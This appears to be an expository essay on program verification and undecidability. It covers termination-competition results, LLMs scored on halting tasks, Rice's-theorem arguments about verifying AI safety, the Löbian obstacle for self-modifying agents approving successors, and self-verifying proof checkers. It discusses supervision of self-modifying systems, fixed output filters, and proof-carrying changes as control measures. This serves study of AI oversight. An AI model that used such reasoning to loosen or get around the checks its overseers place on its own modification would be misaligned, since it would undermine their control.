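| UAutomizer | 1,558 (73%) | 5 | 0 | 583 (27%) |
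| AProVE | 1,011 (47%) | 42 (2%) | 0 | 1,093 (51%) |

The remainder includes timeouts and other failures as well as answers of "unknown", SV-COMP's term for "unsure". Beyer and Strejček do not give separate numbers for these, so the share of tasks on which a tool answered "unknown" could be much smaller.

A tool that reports an endless run must also supply a witness, which is a description of that run, and a separate program called a validator must confirm the witness. The unconfirmed answers are correct reports of endless runs whose witnesses no validator confirmed. The competition did not require confirmed evidence when a tool answered that a program always halts. The one wrong answer in the table is PROTON's report of an endless run in a program that always halts.

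The scoring rewards caution. A correct "halts" earns 2 points and an incorrect one loses 32. A correct and confirmed "does not halt" earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 16. "Unknown" scores zero. With either answer, a guess improves the expected score only if it is more than 94% likely to be right. Graves-CPA, which took part without active support from its developers, gave enough wrong answers to end with −994 points.

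These percentages would be different for another collection of programs. Developers can also see the tasks and use them to improve their tools before the final run. A separate set of 215 termination tasks comes from Linux device drivers, the code that connects the operating system to hardware. On these tasks, UAutomizer scored 201 of a possible 257 points, while PROTON, which won the main category, scored 37.

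The Termination Competition, which covers many kinds of programs and rewriting systems, reported more errors in 2026. Frohn (2026), in *termCOMP ’26*, lists 94 errors by the tool MuVal on C programs and notes a last-minute update. In another category, VeryMax and KoAT gave conflicting answers that the organisers could not resolve.

Endless runs that never repeat are particularly hard to detect. One category at that competition covers string rewriting, in which fixed rules replace parts of a text until none applies. Frohn describes 16 new examples in this category that were meant to run forever without looping. AProVE proved that two of them never halt, though without a certificate that a separate program had checked. All the tools proved that a third example halts, and four tools found a loop in another. AProVE also produced a faulty proof that one example halts. The tools solved none of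 the rest.

Language models can also do this task, though nobody has proved that their answers are sound. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested several models from 2024 and 2025 on the 2,328 termination tasks of SV-COMP 2025. They sampled ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" if the sample included both "halts" and "does not halt". GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third, behind PROTON. Their final answers were "unknown" on 3% and 8% of the tasks, respectively.

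The rule made a large difference for weaker models. Qwen3-32B scored 225 points when Sultan and colleagues used a single answer for each program, and 2,895 with the rule. An unreliable source of answers can therefore become far more useful if it can abstain. The models were much worse at giving evidence for their answers. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run forever, a validator accepted its witness only 41% of the time.

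### Where soundness comes from

What justifies trust in an analyser's definite answers is a mathematical proof about its method, which its designers give outside the tool.

For interval analysis, the designers first show that the range each operation produces contains all the exact results. If a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b between b₁ and b₂, then a + b lies between a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Subtraction, comparison and every other operation in the language need a similar argument.

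They then show by induction that the final range at the top of a loop covers the value before every pass. It covers the value on first arrival, and if it covers the value before one pass, it also covers the value before the next, because the analyser stopped only when another round added nothing to the range.

The analyser calculates that i lies between 0 and 12 without carrying out either argument. It need not even be able to express the claim that its ranges are correct. The designers prove that claim, using ordinary mathematics they already accept.

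An analyser's correctness proof covers its method, but its code may still contain bugs. AProVE, for example, produced a faulty proof, and Frohn also reports a bug in another tool, NTI. Competitions therefore use witnesses and certificates, which are evidence that is usually much easier to check than to find. SV-COMP gives validators 1.5 minutes of processor time to check a witness to a violation, compared with 15 minutes for the original task.

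But users then have to trust the validator. Beyer and Strejček write that the correct verdict on a witness is often unknown, and that the organisers then treat the validators' results as votes, which settle the verdict if at least two validators give a result and at least 75% of those results agree. Frohn's list of discussion topics for the Termination Competition includes whether to allow certifiers that are not themselves certified. At some point, people have to accept a checker because they have examined it or because they trust those who have.

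### Does Rice's theorem rule out verified safe AI?

Several authors have argued that undecidability makes it impossible to verify that an advanced AI system is safe. According to Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), for example, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded in 2021 that nobody can ensure control over intelligent systems in general, because a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem.

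The reason is the same as the one given earlier for programs that list the number 7. We can write a program that runs a harmless program p on x and then does something harmful. This program does harm exactly when p halts on x, so a checker that could always tell whether a program does harm could also decide whether p halts on x.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) develops the argument much further in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He defines an alignment property as a set that contains some, but not all, of the functions a program might compute. A universal alignment verifier would decide, for any program, whether the function it computes is in the set. Rice's theorem implies that no such verifier exists. He concludes that no method of certifying the safety of a highly expressive system can be infallible (make no errors), complete (miss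 no safe system) and tractable (finish in a reasonable time) at once.

A sound analyser that may answer "unsure" is compatible with this result, because it gives up completeness. An operator who runs only programs for which the analyser answers "satisfies" will reject some safe programs, but will never run one that violates the specification.

Designers can also write the system so that a proof is possible, rather than having to verify an arbitrary program. For example, a programmer who wants the interval analysis above to succeed can set s to 1 directly instead of calculating it as y − x. Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some programs, but not that any particular design is among them. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed finite system can be verified at one moment, although he stresses that this may be intractable in the worst case.

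Gumbau Mezquita also answers a 2025 proposal from Melo and colleagues, who argued for AI systems that are finite and always halt, so that a verifier could check them exhaustively. Halting alone is not enough. If a program always halts, a verifier can find its output on any one input by running it, but a property such as "never outputs 7" concerns infinitely many inputs. For any program p and input x, we can write a program that outputs 7 on input n if p halts on x within n steps, and outputs 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it never outputs 7 exactly when p runs forever on x, so a method that decided the property would also decide halting. Finiteness does make the question decidable, but exhaustive checking is infeasible at realistic sizes, because a computer with 15 GB of memory has about 2 to the power of 120 billion possible memory states. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Boris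 Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no method can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. But this again concerns a method for arbitrary sentences. A particular sentence about a particular design may have a short proof, as with the loop above, which needed only five rounds of arithmetic.

Fox disputes the use of Rice's theorem. He gives a separate formal account of traits people might want in machines, such as being contained or moral, and finds that the theorem does not in general settle whether someone can decide if an arbitrary machine has a given trait. He concludes that such a decision is not necessarily impossible, which is weaker than showing that it is possible, and he calls certainty about a system's behaviour a tremendously high bar. He adds that people would first have to state what they want precisely enough for a machine to interpret it. An analyser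 cannot help with that, because it starts from a specification.

The reply that designers choose the program is weaker for a system that rewrites itself, because the designers do not write the later versions. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification. He infers that a system can have lasting certification only if it has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is therefore no longer general.

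That conclusion depends on how much freedom we take "general" to require. Suppose all of a system's outputs pass through a fixed filter that blocks the number 7. If the system can modify everything except the filter, no later version will output 7, whatever else changes. Gumbau Mezquita counts such shields as sacrifices, and this one does limit which programs the system can become, but the system can still change in many other ways.

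He argues similarly that any supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and would need its own supervisor. The competitions suggest a way to weaken this requirement. If the supervised system has to supply a proof with each proposed change, the supervisor only needs to check proofs, which a simple program can do. The supervisor will reject some safe changes because the system can't find proofs for them. Changes to the filter or the proof checker itself are harder to handle, since someone has to establish that the replacement is sound.

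## Why the analysers' methods do not give an agent trust in its successor

The designers of a program analyser can prove from outside that it is sound, and the analyser itself never has to use that proof. But sometimes a program must itself vouch for another program that reasons the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), while working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

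An agent here is a program that chooses actions, which can include building another agent or rewriting itself. An agent "tiles" when it produces a successor of the same design, which produces another, and so on. According to *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, one such agent trusts later ones if it can prove that they will reach true conclusions. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that uses the same proof system.

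### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent A controls a robot arm in a closed box with ingredients for a cake and a red button that kills a puppy. A commenter invented this example during the 2013 exchange. A reasons in a theory T, which consists of PA and a description of the box. For each action b, let safe(b) be the sentence that neither b nor anything b switches on does harm. A takes an action b only after finding a proof of safe(b) in T.

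A now considers handing the arm to a new controller, B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. Switching on B is an action, so A needs a T-proof that everything B does will be safe. The natural argument has four lines, where □ means "provable in T".

1. If B does b, then B has found a T-proof of safe(b).
2. So if B does b, then □safe(b).
3. □safe(b) → safe(b).
4. So if B does b, then safe(b).

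A can establish the first two lines by reading B's program. Line 3 is a reflection statement, and A needs it for every action B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for an action only if T proves that the action is safe. So if T proved line 3 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including pressing the button.

A cannot even rule out that B, which has the same rule and the same theory T, will press the button. T proves that pressing it is unsafe, because the description of the box includes the puppy. B will press it only if T also proves that pressing it is safe, and T would then be inconsistent. So to prove that B won't press it, A has to prove that T is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

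By the same argument, A cannot prove that whatever it does tomorrow will be safe, even if nobody changes its program overnight. More computing power wouldn't help, because no T-proof of line 3 exists.

A can avoid line 3 if it can predict what B will do. If A can work out that B will stir the batter and then stop, and can prove that stirring is safe, it can approve B without trusting B's proofs in general. But if A could predict and check all of B's actions, it would have little reason to build B. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) addresses the harder case, in which an agent must reason reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent than it is. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author cannot predict exactly what a character smarter than the author would do.

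*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also distinguishes between a single action and all possible actions. It is easier for an agent to accept another agent's judgement that one particular action is allowed than to affirm every such judgement the other might ever make, and handing over control requires affirming them all.

### A chain of theories that runs out

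Löb's theorem prevents a theory from trusting itself, but a theory can trust a weaker one. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines one proof system as trusting another about φ if the first proves "if the second proves φ, then φ is true".

We can use this to build a chain of theories. Let T₀ be the theory T above. T₁ is T₀ with all the reflection statements for T₀ added as axioms, so for every sentence φ it has the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ adds the reflection statements for T₁ in the same way, and T₃ adds those for T₂. If T₀ is sound, every theory in the chain is sound.

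An agent that acts on proofs in T₃ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₂. The four-line argument now works because line 3 has become "if T₂ proves safe(b), then safe(b)", which is an axiom of T₃. The first agent doesn't have to consider later generations separately, because its successor will build another agent only after proving that doing so is safe.

| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Theories in the chain it can trust |
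|---|---|---|
| Founder | T₃ | T₂, T₁, T₀ |
| First successor | T₂ | T₁, T₀ |
| Second successor | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None |

The founder's line therefore ends after three further generations, unless the last agent approves a successor that uses a weaker theory than T₀. PA can prove the reflection statements for any finite set of its own axioms, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* mentions a similar fact about the consistency of finite parts of ZFC. So a fourth successor could use finitely many of PA's induction axioms, but it would be weaker than the third.

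Starting at a higher level gives more generations. A founder that used the union of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on could approve a successor at any level, say level one billion, which would leave a billion generations after that. But the founder has to choose some level, and each later successor must have a lower one.

A billion generations might well be enough, but the number of generations isn't the only difficulty. Every replacement uses up at least one level, even if the new agent differs only trivially from the old one, because two agents on the same level can't vouch for each other. Nor can an agent approve a successor with a stronger theory than its own. Each agent in the chain can therefore prove less than the one that built it, while people who think about self-improving systems expect each version to reason at least as well as the last.

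### The exchange of 2013

The argument about program analysers began in the comments on a LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time. He argued that theoretical discovery is often needlessly slow, so researchers who know where to look can still find easy and important results. One of his examples was a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano and others, which MIRI hoped would help with the Löbian obstacle.

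Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on both AI and program verification, replied that MIRI had oversold this result. He doubted that the obstacle was worth studying, for two reasons. People predict their own future behaviour reasonably well, and he had seen no argument that AI systems should be different. Researchers also routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable, and he wrote that this is because undecidability doesn't really come up in practice.

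A commenter who worked on the semantics of programming languages was appalled by this last remark. The commenter wrote that researchers in that field run into Rice's theorem all the time and make progress by restricting the programs they consider. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result but thought Steinhardt's comparison a bit unfair. He said that when a program works by searching for proofs, simple arguments like Gödel's show that we can't prove the kind of claim MIRI wanted. He added that most interesting methods of reasoning are harder to prove things about than a simple proof search.

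In *All of JGWeissman's Comments + Replies*, JGWeissman asked whether program analysis could let an agent predict, by abstract reasoning and much faster than by simulating itself, that its own future decisions would serve its goals. Steinhardt replied that an analyser accepts any program, including its own code, and that nothing special happens when it analyses itself. He added that an AI system that gets "unsure" about a change to its own code can try a different one. He described the halting problem as "closely related to Lob's theorem" and explained that analysers deal with the halting problem by over-approximating.

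JGWeissman agreed that this is a good way to deal with the halting problem, but did not think the two results were related closely enough for a way round one to be a way round the other. JGWeissman argued that analysers avoid Löb's theorem because they "are not generally powerful, and do not assert their own soundness". JGWeissman had written a verifier for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. It tracks which types of value could be on a program's stack after each instruction, and checks that the next instruction can use them. A person had devised that form of proof, and the tool only filled in the details. The agent in MIRI's problem would have to devise its own forms of proof and also assert that its proof system was sound.

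The second of these two differences is the important one. An analyser could search for any proof in ZFC, without human guidance on the proof's form, and Löb's theorem still wouldn't stop it from checking sorting programs or device drivers. The theorem matters when the analyser has to establish that its own proofs are reliable. General power is relevant only because a very weak system can't express that claim.

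Steinhardt then suggested that Gödel's theorem is the stronger obstacle. He thought that a theory that settled every question could also trust itself, so overcoming Gödel's theorem would mean overcoming Löb's. JGWeissman was inclined to agree but thought the point irrelevant, because program analysers "don't overcome Godelian obstacles, they just cope with" them. This correctly answers the argument as Steinhardt put it, because even if a complete theory could trust itself, nothing would follow about an analyser that is incomplete and reports when it cannot decide a question.

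In *All of Benya's Comments + Replies*, Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the obstacle with MIRI and posted as Benya, called the program analysis example "pretty terrible". MIRI's argument didn't depend on the mistaken belief that Rice's theorem makes program analysis impossible. The obvious way to keep a self-modifying system safe is to require a proof that each new version is safe. But even for a trivial change, the system would try to prove the new version safe on the grounds that it will only do what it proves to be safe. For that argument to work, the system must prove that its own proof system is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out.

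Steinhardt answered with a design for a program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its record of the world and calculates a utility, which is a number for how well things are going. Before the program replaces its method of choosing actions, it requires a proof that from some step onwards the new method will always give a higher utility than the old one would have. Steinhardt thought this was probably undecidable for arbitrary methods, but the program can choose a new method that is easy to reason about. He suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces, or requiring every proposed change to come with a proof that it is safe. He agreed that "the new version will only do what it proves safe" does not work as a proof. He therefore thought MIRI should use a less naive method rather than develop a new branch of logic to make the naive one work.

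Fallenstein confirmed that Steinhardt's condition is undecidable. As in the halting proof, we can write a new method that runs the supposed checker on the method's own code and then does whatever makes the checker's answer wrong. But Fallenstein added that the work on the Löbian obstacle "has nothing to do with trying to work around undecidability". Fallenstein admitted having briefly hoped, at a workshop that April, to make progress by working around undecidability, until Christiano explained why it wouldn't work.

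Fallenstein added that MIRI had started from the same strategy of requiring an attached proof. Steinhardt evidently believed that a system following this strategy would be safe, presumably because he believed that a change is safe if there is a proof that it is. So he was relying on the reflection principle while denying that the system needed it. In a long series of systems, the first designers can't examine the millionth version, because its much cleverer predecessor will have built it on principles they don't understand. They have to rely on a general argument that each version builds only safe successors. The first system isn't clever enough to examine the millionth version either, so it needs the same argument.

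Steinhardt wasn't sure that he would reason this way, and left most of the technical points for a conversation with Christiano in person.

### What each method does for a successor

Steinhardt's division of the world into pieces works well when the analyser can read the successor's behaviour from its program. Suppose the arm in the box with the button moves along a track from 0 to 100 cm, and the button is somewhere beyond 90. A new controller has simple rules of movement, and the analyser divides the track into three pieces.

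| Piece | Position of the arm | What the controller does there | Where the arm can be next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 to just under 60 | Moves up to 20 cm either way | Left or middle |
| Middle | 60 to just under 90 | Moves back 10 to 20 cm | Left or middle |
| Right | 90 to 100 | Anything | Anywhere |

The analyser draws an arrow from one piece to another if any position in the first could lead to any position in the second. No arrow goes from left or middle to right. An arm that starts at 0 will therefore never reach the button, however long the controller runs. Like the intervals in the previous section, this is an over-approximation, and it does not depend on trusting anyone's proofs.

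If that controller is replaced with B, which moves the arm to a position when it finds a T-proof that doing so is safe, the analyser has to decide whether to draw an arrow from middle to right. It can leave the arrow out only if it can establish that T does not prove that a move to 95 cm is safe. T proves that this move is unsafe, so the analyser needs to know that T is consistent. If its own verdicts depend on proofs in T, it can't establish this, so it keeps the arrow and returns the verdict "unsure". Cutting the track into smaller pieces doesn't help, because the analyser still can't establish that T is consistent.

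A fixed stop that blocks every position beyond 90 cm, like the earlier filter that blocked the number 7, would let the analyser remove the arrow. But this works only because a simple test identifies the dangerous positions at the moment of action. Such a test would be much harder to write for harm that appears years later through a long chain of causes.

As long as T is sound, an agent that rejects every "unsure" successor never approves a harmful one. Steinhardt's advice to try another change makes sense when some changes are easier to check than others. But every successor whose safety depends on trusting T will get the answer "unsure", so the agent will reject them all, however many it tries.

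The agent can then choose an easier program, such as the simple controller in the table, a fixed list of responses that it has checked one by one, or an agent one level down in the chain of theories. All of these can be useful, but none can both find its own solutions and rely on T as fully as the first agent did.

An agent may also want to change its code without changing what it does. The inventor of the puppy example asked about a system that proposes to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. Under A's rule, even this change fails. A may be able to prove that the new version will make exactly the same choices as the old one, but it cannot prove that the old one's future choices would be safe. This rule is too strict here. Steinhardt suggested elsewhere in the thread that one wants to prove a "contract" between the old program and the new one, such as sufficiently similar behaviour,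 and that existing tools are fairly good at this. If A's designers allow any replacement that provably makes the same choices, A can accept the faster routine.

But B is meant to find proofs that A would miss, so its choices will be different. The designers could loosen the contract so that A may switch on another agent if T proves that the agent takes an ordinary action only when it has a T-proof that the action is safe, and switches on other agents only under this same contract. The series can then continue without losing a level each time. The designers can also argue that the series is safe. If harm occurred, an ordinary action by some agent in the series must have caused it. That agent would have had a T-proof that the action was safe, which is impossible if T is sound.

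This is a good answer for designers who are willing to trust T permanently. The designers supply the soundness argument, as with interval analysis, and the agents follow the contract without being able to show that it is a good one. A LessWrong commenter who proposed a similar restriction asked whether its drawback was too severe, since the series could never improve its basic logic. An agent that found a better theory than T could not judge whether it should be allowed to use that theory, and would need its designers to change the contract.

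Requiring B to supply a proof that it is safe in general doesn't help, because T contains no such proof. The problem is solved if B instead has to supply a proof for each action. For example, B might send A a T-proof that moving the arm to 30 cm is safe. A checks it line by line and then has its own proof of safe(b), so it can move the arm. A doesn't need □safe(b) → safe(b), because it has the proof itself instead of just the knowledge that one exists.

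A then remains in charge and uses B as an adviser. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* makes a related proposal, in which the second agent may think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. But A has to check every action before it happens, so B can act no faster than A can check, and A can never stop supervising.

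The last suggestion is to run the analyser on its own code. Steinhardt was right that this is ordinary. An analyser may well establish that its own code always halts, or that it never reads memory it shouldn't. But the specification that matters for trust is that whenever the analyser answers "satisfies", the program it analysed does satisfy its specification.

An analyser could search for T-proofs with no time limit and answer "satisfies" when it finds one. If it finds a T-proof that its "satisfies" answers are always correct, then for every program and specification, T proves "if T proves that the program satisfies the specification, then it does". By Löb's theorem, T also proves that every program satisfies every specification, including that "print 7" never prints 7, which makes T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the analyser will never answer "satisfies" about its own reliability,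 even if it is reliable. A second analyser with a stronger theory, such as T₁, could confirm that the first one is reliable, but T₁ does not prove that the second one is.

### Whether an agent needs proofs at all

By the end of the exchange, Steinhardt's main objection had shifted from program analysis to whether the problem would arise in practice. He said that MIRI's arguments began to look "really fishy" when he thought about concrete cases. He thought anything like human reasoning was unlikely to run into Löb's theorem, and the examples he knew from AI and verification all suggested the same. He wanted MIRI to produce realistic examples before putting so much work into the problem.

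Fallenstein could offer only toy models, in which an agent has an exact logical description of its surroundings and cannot approve its successor. Nobody could give an example of a realistic self-modifying AI that ran into the obstacle, because nobody knew how to write down a general AI. Fallenstein also agreed that ordinary human reasoning shouldn't run into the obstacle, and the disagreement was about whether such reasoning is reliable enough.

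Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to make itself vastly more intelligent while keeping its values. It makes billions of changes, most of them small, and checks each one by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that it would either end up with very different values or realise that it couldn't be confident enough and stop. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the required confidence for most of the changes.

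Arithmetic supports the worry about small errors. If each of a billion changes has a one in a million chance of being harmful, we should expect about a thousand harmful ones. For a 99% chance that none is harmful, the risk for each has to be about one in a hundred billion, if the risks are independent. Engineers don't normally reach such figures by inspecting a design and thinking hard about it. But the risk has to be that low only if a harmful change can't be noticed and reversed, and people manage long projects largely by correcting their mistakes.

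*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proofs would give an agent the missing confidence in its successor. An agent that proves things about its surroundings has to start from assumptions about how likely different surroundings are and how reliable its own memory is. Because these assumptions are arbitrary, the book concludes that the agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than another agent's statistical calculations. This is a serious objection to treating a proof of safety as a guarantee, but it doesn't fully answer Fallenstein. A billion proofs that depend on the same doubtful assumption share one risk, whereas each of a billion separate judgements may add its own.

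Other commenters thought proof was unnecessary. One pointed to GOLUM, a proposed design that would test a new version of itself by running it in simulation. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent that. But a test covers only the situations that someone thinks to simulate, and Fallenstein was worried about situations very unlike any test. In Fallenstein's example, a distant descendant with the computing power of entire solar systems might run simulations that happened to contain suffering beings.

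Fallenstein eventually suggested that Steinhardt expected there to be a way of reasoning that is more like human thought than like formal logic. It would escape Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for a system that modifies itself. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought such a method possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI researchers would find one without looking for it.

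Neither of them could settle this, and Steinhardt may be right to doubt the importance of the obstacle even though his analogy fails. The derivation applies to an agent that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory, and it isn't a reason to build one. In another LessWrong comment, Fallenstein accepted that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities. MIRI studied self-reference in ordinary logic partly because logicians understand it so well, and it wasn't certain that any of the results would carry over to such a reasoner.

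*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes how Löb's theorem slowed the study of agents that need proofs. It credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches some first results of that kind for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility.

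## Languages in which every program halts, and proof checkers that check themselves

A program analyser must handle any program a user gives it. A language designer can instead rule out programs that run forever. Computer scientists call a language total if every program in it halts on every input.

Every program in a total language halts, so a program that always prints "halts" trivially solves the language's halting problem. A reasoner that uses only such a language still faces the Löbian obstacle, which should disappear if it came from undecidable halting. People who build proof checkers have had to deal with the obstacle too.

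### How the rules guarantee halting

Rocq and Agda are total languages that are also proof checkers. Roughly, they let a function call itself only on a smaller part of its input. Factorial meets this condition. The factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of n + 1 is n + 1 times the factorial of n, so each call is on a number one smaller than the last, and the calls end at 0. The Collatz process fails the condition because it goes from n to the larger number 3n + 1 when n is odd.

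The rule also excludes some programs that do halt. One common sorting method picks an item from a list, separates the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts those two lists in the same way. The lists keep getting shorter, but they don't count as parts of the original list under the rule. The programmer can get the program accepted by supplying a proof that the lists shrink. Nobody has such a proof for the Collatz process, and there can be none for an interpreter that runs arbitrary Python programs, since some of those never stop.

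Other questions about total programs are still undecidable, as Rice showed.

### Why a total language cannot run all its own programs

An interpreter takes a program's text and an input, and returns what the program would output. Programmers often write a language's interpreter in the language itself, but in a total language this is impossible, at least in the usual sense.

Suppose we number all the programs in a total language that take a number and return a number. Suppose also that the language contains an interpreter run(p, x), which returns the output of program p on input x. We can then write

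d(x) = run(x, x) + 1

The program d is constructed in the same way as Avigad's program s. The rules allow d because it only calls the interpreter and adds one, so it has some number k. Its output on k would then have to be one more than itself. An ordinary language avoids this contradiction because d runs forever on k.

A total language can contain an interpreter with a step limit, which programmers call fuel. It returns the program's output if the program finishes within the limit and "out of fuel" otherwise. Suppose d uses this interpreter with a limit of a million steps, and returns 0 when the fuel runs out. When run on its own number, d has to simulate a million steps of itself before it can finish, so the simulated copy can't finish within the limit. The interpreter therefore returns "out of fuel", much as an analyser might return "unsure", and d returns 0.

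*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, a typed language in which every program halts. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang) describes a widespread belief that the diagonal argument also ruled out self-interpreters for such languages. An expression's type is the kind of thing it is, such as a number or a function from numbers to numbers. In F-omega, the type of the data that represents a program depends on the program's type, whereas code numbers all have the same type. The diagonal argument needs the expression run(x, x), which uses x both as a program and as that program's input. The type checker rejects this expression, so the argument can't be carried out.

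The exception depends on a generous definition of "interpreter". In slides on the paper, Érdi (2015) points out that the conversion of a program into its representation happens outside the language, where nothing limits how much work it does. It could run the program to its final form and store the result beside a code number, so that the "interpreter" would only have to read off the result. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016), Andrej Bauer found that the definition's conditions allow a self-interpreter for practically any total language with numbers and pairs. He admitted that his construction abused the definition.

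A self-reducer would be closer to an ordinary interpreter, because it takes a represented program and computes the program's final form itself. Greg Brown reports in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* that nobody has written one for a language of this kind, and he offers a version that runs on fuel.

### Why a proof of halting would prove consistency

In Rocq, a proof is a program, and the statement it proves is the program's type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The false statement ⊥ is a type with no values.

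Rocq has to exclude endless loops because accepting them would give every statement a proof. A function that does nothing but call itself never has to return a value, so it could have any type, including ⊥.

Normalisation is the property that every program, run one step at a time, reaches a final form with no steps left. If Rocq has this property, it is consistent:

1. Suppose that some Rocq program has type ⊥.
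2. Running a program doesn't change its type, so whatever remains after each step also has type ⊥.
3. The program eventually reaches a final form, which is a value of type ⊥.
4. But ⊥ has no values. So no program has type ⊥, and Rocq has no proof of ⊥.

This argument can be formalised in Rocq, so if Rocq proved its own normalisation, it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it would then be inconsistent.

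So if Rocq does normalise, the program that always prints "halts" is a perfect halting checker for it, but Rocq can't prove that the checker is right about all programs. It can confirm the verdict on any particular program and input by running the program.

In 1997, Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner used Rocq to prove normalisation for the Calculus of Constructions, a weaker language than Rocq's own, and built a fully verified proof checker for it. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) recounts that Barras later added a hierarchy of universes (types whose members are themselves types) and a general way to define data types, but assumed normalisation for this larger language. The 1997 result is like T₁ proving that T₀ is trustworthy in the chain of theories described earlier.

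But a logic can be consistent without normalisation. Lean is a proof checker with a logic similar to Rocq's. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) uses a construction by Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand to give a short Lean program that never reaches a final form. Yet Carneiro had earlier shown that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if ZFC is consistent with certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. Some features of Lean 4 need further argument.

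### Faithful code and sound rules

The kernel of a proof checker is the part that decides whether to accept a proof. Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, separates confidence in a checker's logic from the belief that its program accepts only theorems of that logic. Let us call a checker faithful if it has the latter property. The two claims are then:

- **The checker is faithful.** If it accepts φ, then □φ.
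- **The logic is sound.** If □φ, then φ.

Faithfulness and soundness together imply that whatever the checker accepts is true. Faithfulness is an ordinary claim about what a program does, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a theory from proving that its own checker is faithful. The soundness claim, however, is the reflection principle.

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa can be extended by proving that each new checker is faithful, without proving that it is sound. Davis started with a simple checker, A, and used it to verify that a more capable checker, B, accepts only formulas that A would also accept. B could then verify a third checker, C, and so on, up to a prover that searches for proofs itself. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how the kernel establishes these extensions when Milawa starts up. The proofs contain about 13,000 theorems.

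Every checker in this series uses the same logic, so the logic does not get weaker from one checker to the next. Each step needs only "if B accepts φ, then □φ". The series is a working example of the contract from the previous section, and here too no checker establishes that the rules themselves are sound.

To show that, Davis and Magnus Myreen used HOL4, a separate proof checker with a stronger logic. In an earlier version of the paper, they used it to prove that Milawa's logic is sound. They separately proved that Milawa's kernel, 2,000 lines of Lisp, is faithful to that logic. They then combined both results with a verified version of Lisp for x86 processors, so their final theorem covers the machine code that runs.

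### Rocq and Lean

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, describes Rocq's logic in Rocq and includes a verified type checker. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) lists the main results. Carrying out a program's steps in a different order doesn't change where it can end up, and running it preserves its type. The type checker is correct and complete, which means it accepts exactly the programs that the rules allow. Another verified procedure removes the proofs and types from a program before it runs.

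The correctness of the checker depends on normalisation. Types in Rocq can contain programs, such as the length 2 + 2 in "lists of length 2 + 2". To decide whether this type matches "lists of length 4", the checker has to run the program, so it is only sure to halt if the programs inside types do. The checker is itself a Rocq program, and Rocq accepts only programs that halt, so normalisation is needed to define it. Since Rocq can't prove its own normalisation, MetaRocq's developers assume it. By the four-step argument above, this assumption implies that Rocq is consistent, so the verified checker gives no independent reason to believe that it is.

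The developers also assume that the part of Rocq that enforces the rule on recursive calls is correct. Carneiro notes that this part has caused soundness bugs, and that MetaRocq can't yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks two of Rocq's features.

Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean written in Lean. He thought it unlikely that Lean could prove that the checker halts, so he gave it fuel, which means that it stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds. That was enough to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the packages it depends on. The check took 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original C++ kernel. The correctness theorems cover only the answers the checker returns before its fuel runs out.

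Carneiro has proved that the checker's four central functions meet their specifications for a fixed set of earlier definitions. For example, when the checker assigns a type to an expression, the rules give the expression that type. The proofs rely on some conjectures, including that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro published a proof of this conjecture but later found an error in it. The verification also doesn't cover inductive types, which include the natural numbers and lists, or the operation that adds a new definition, without which a kernel is unusable.

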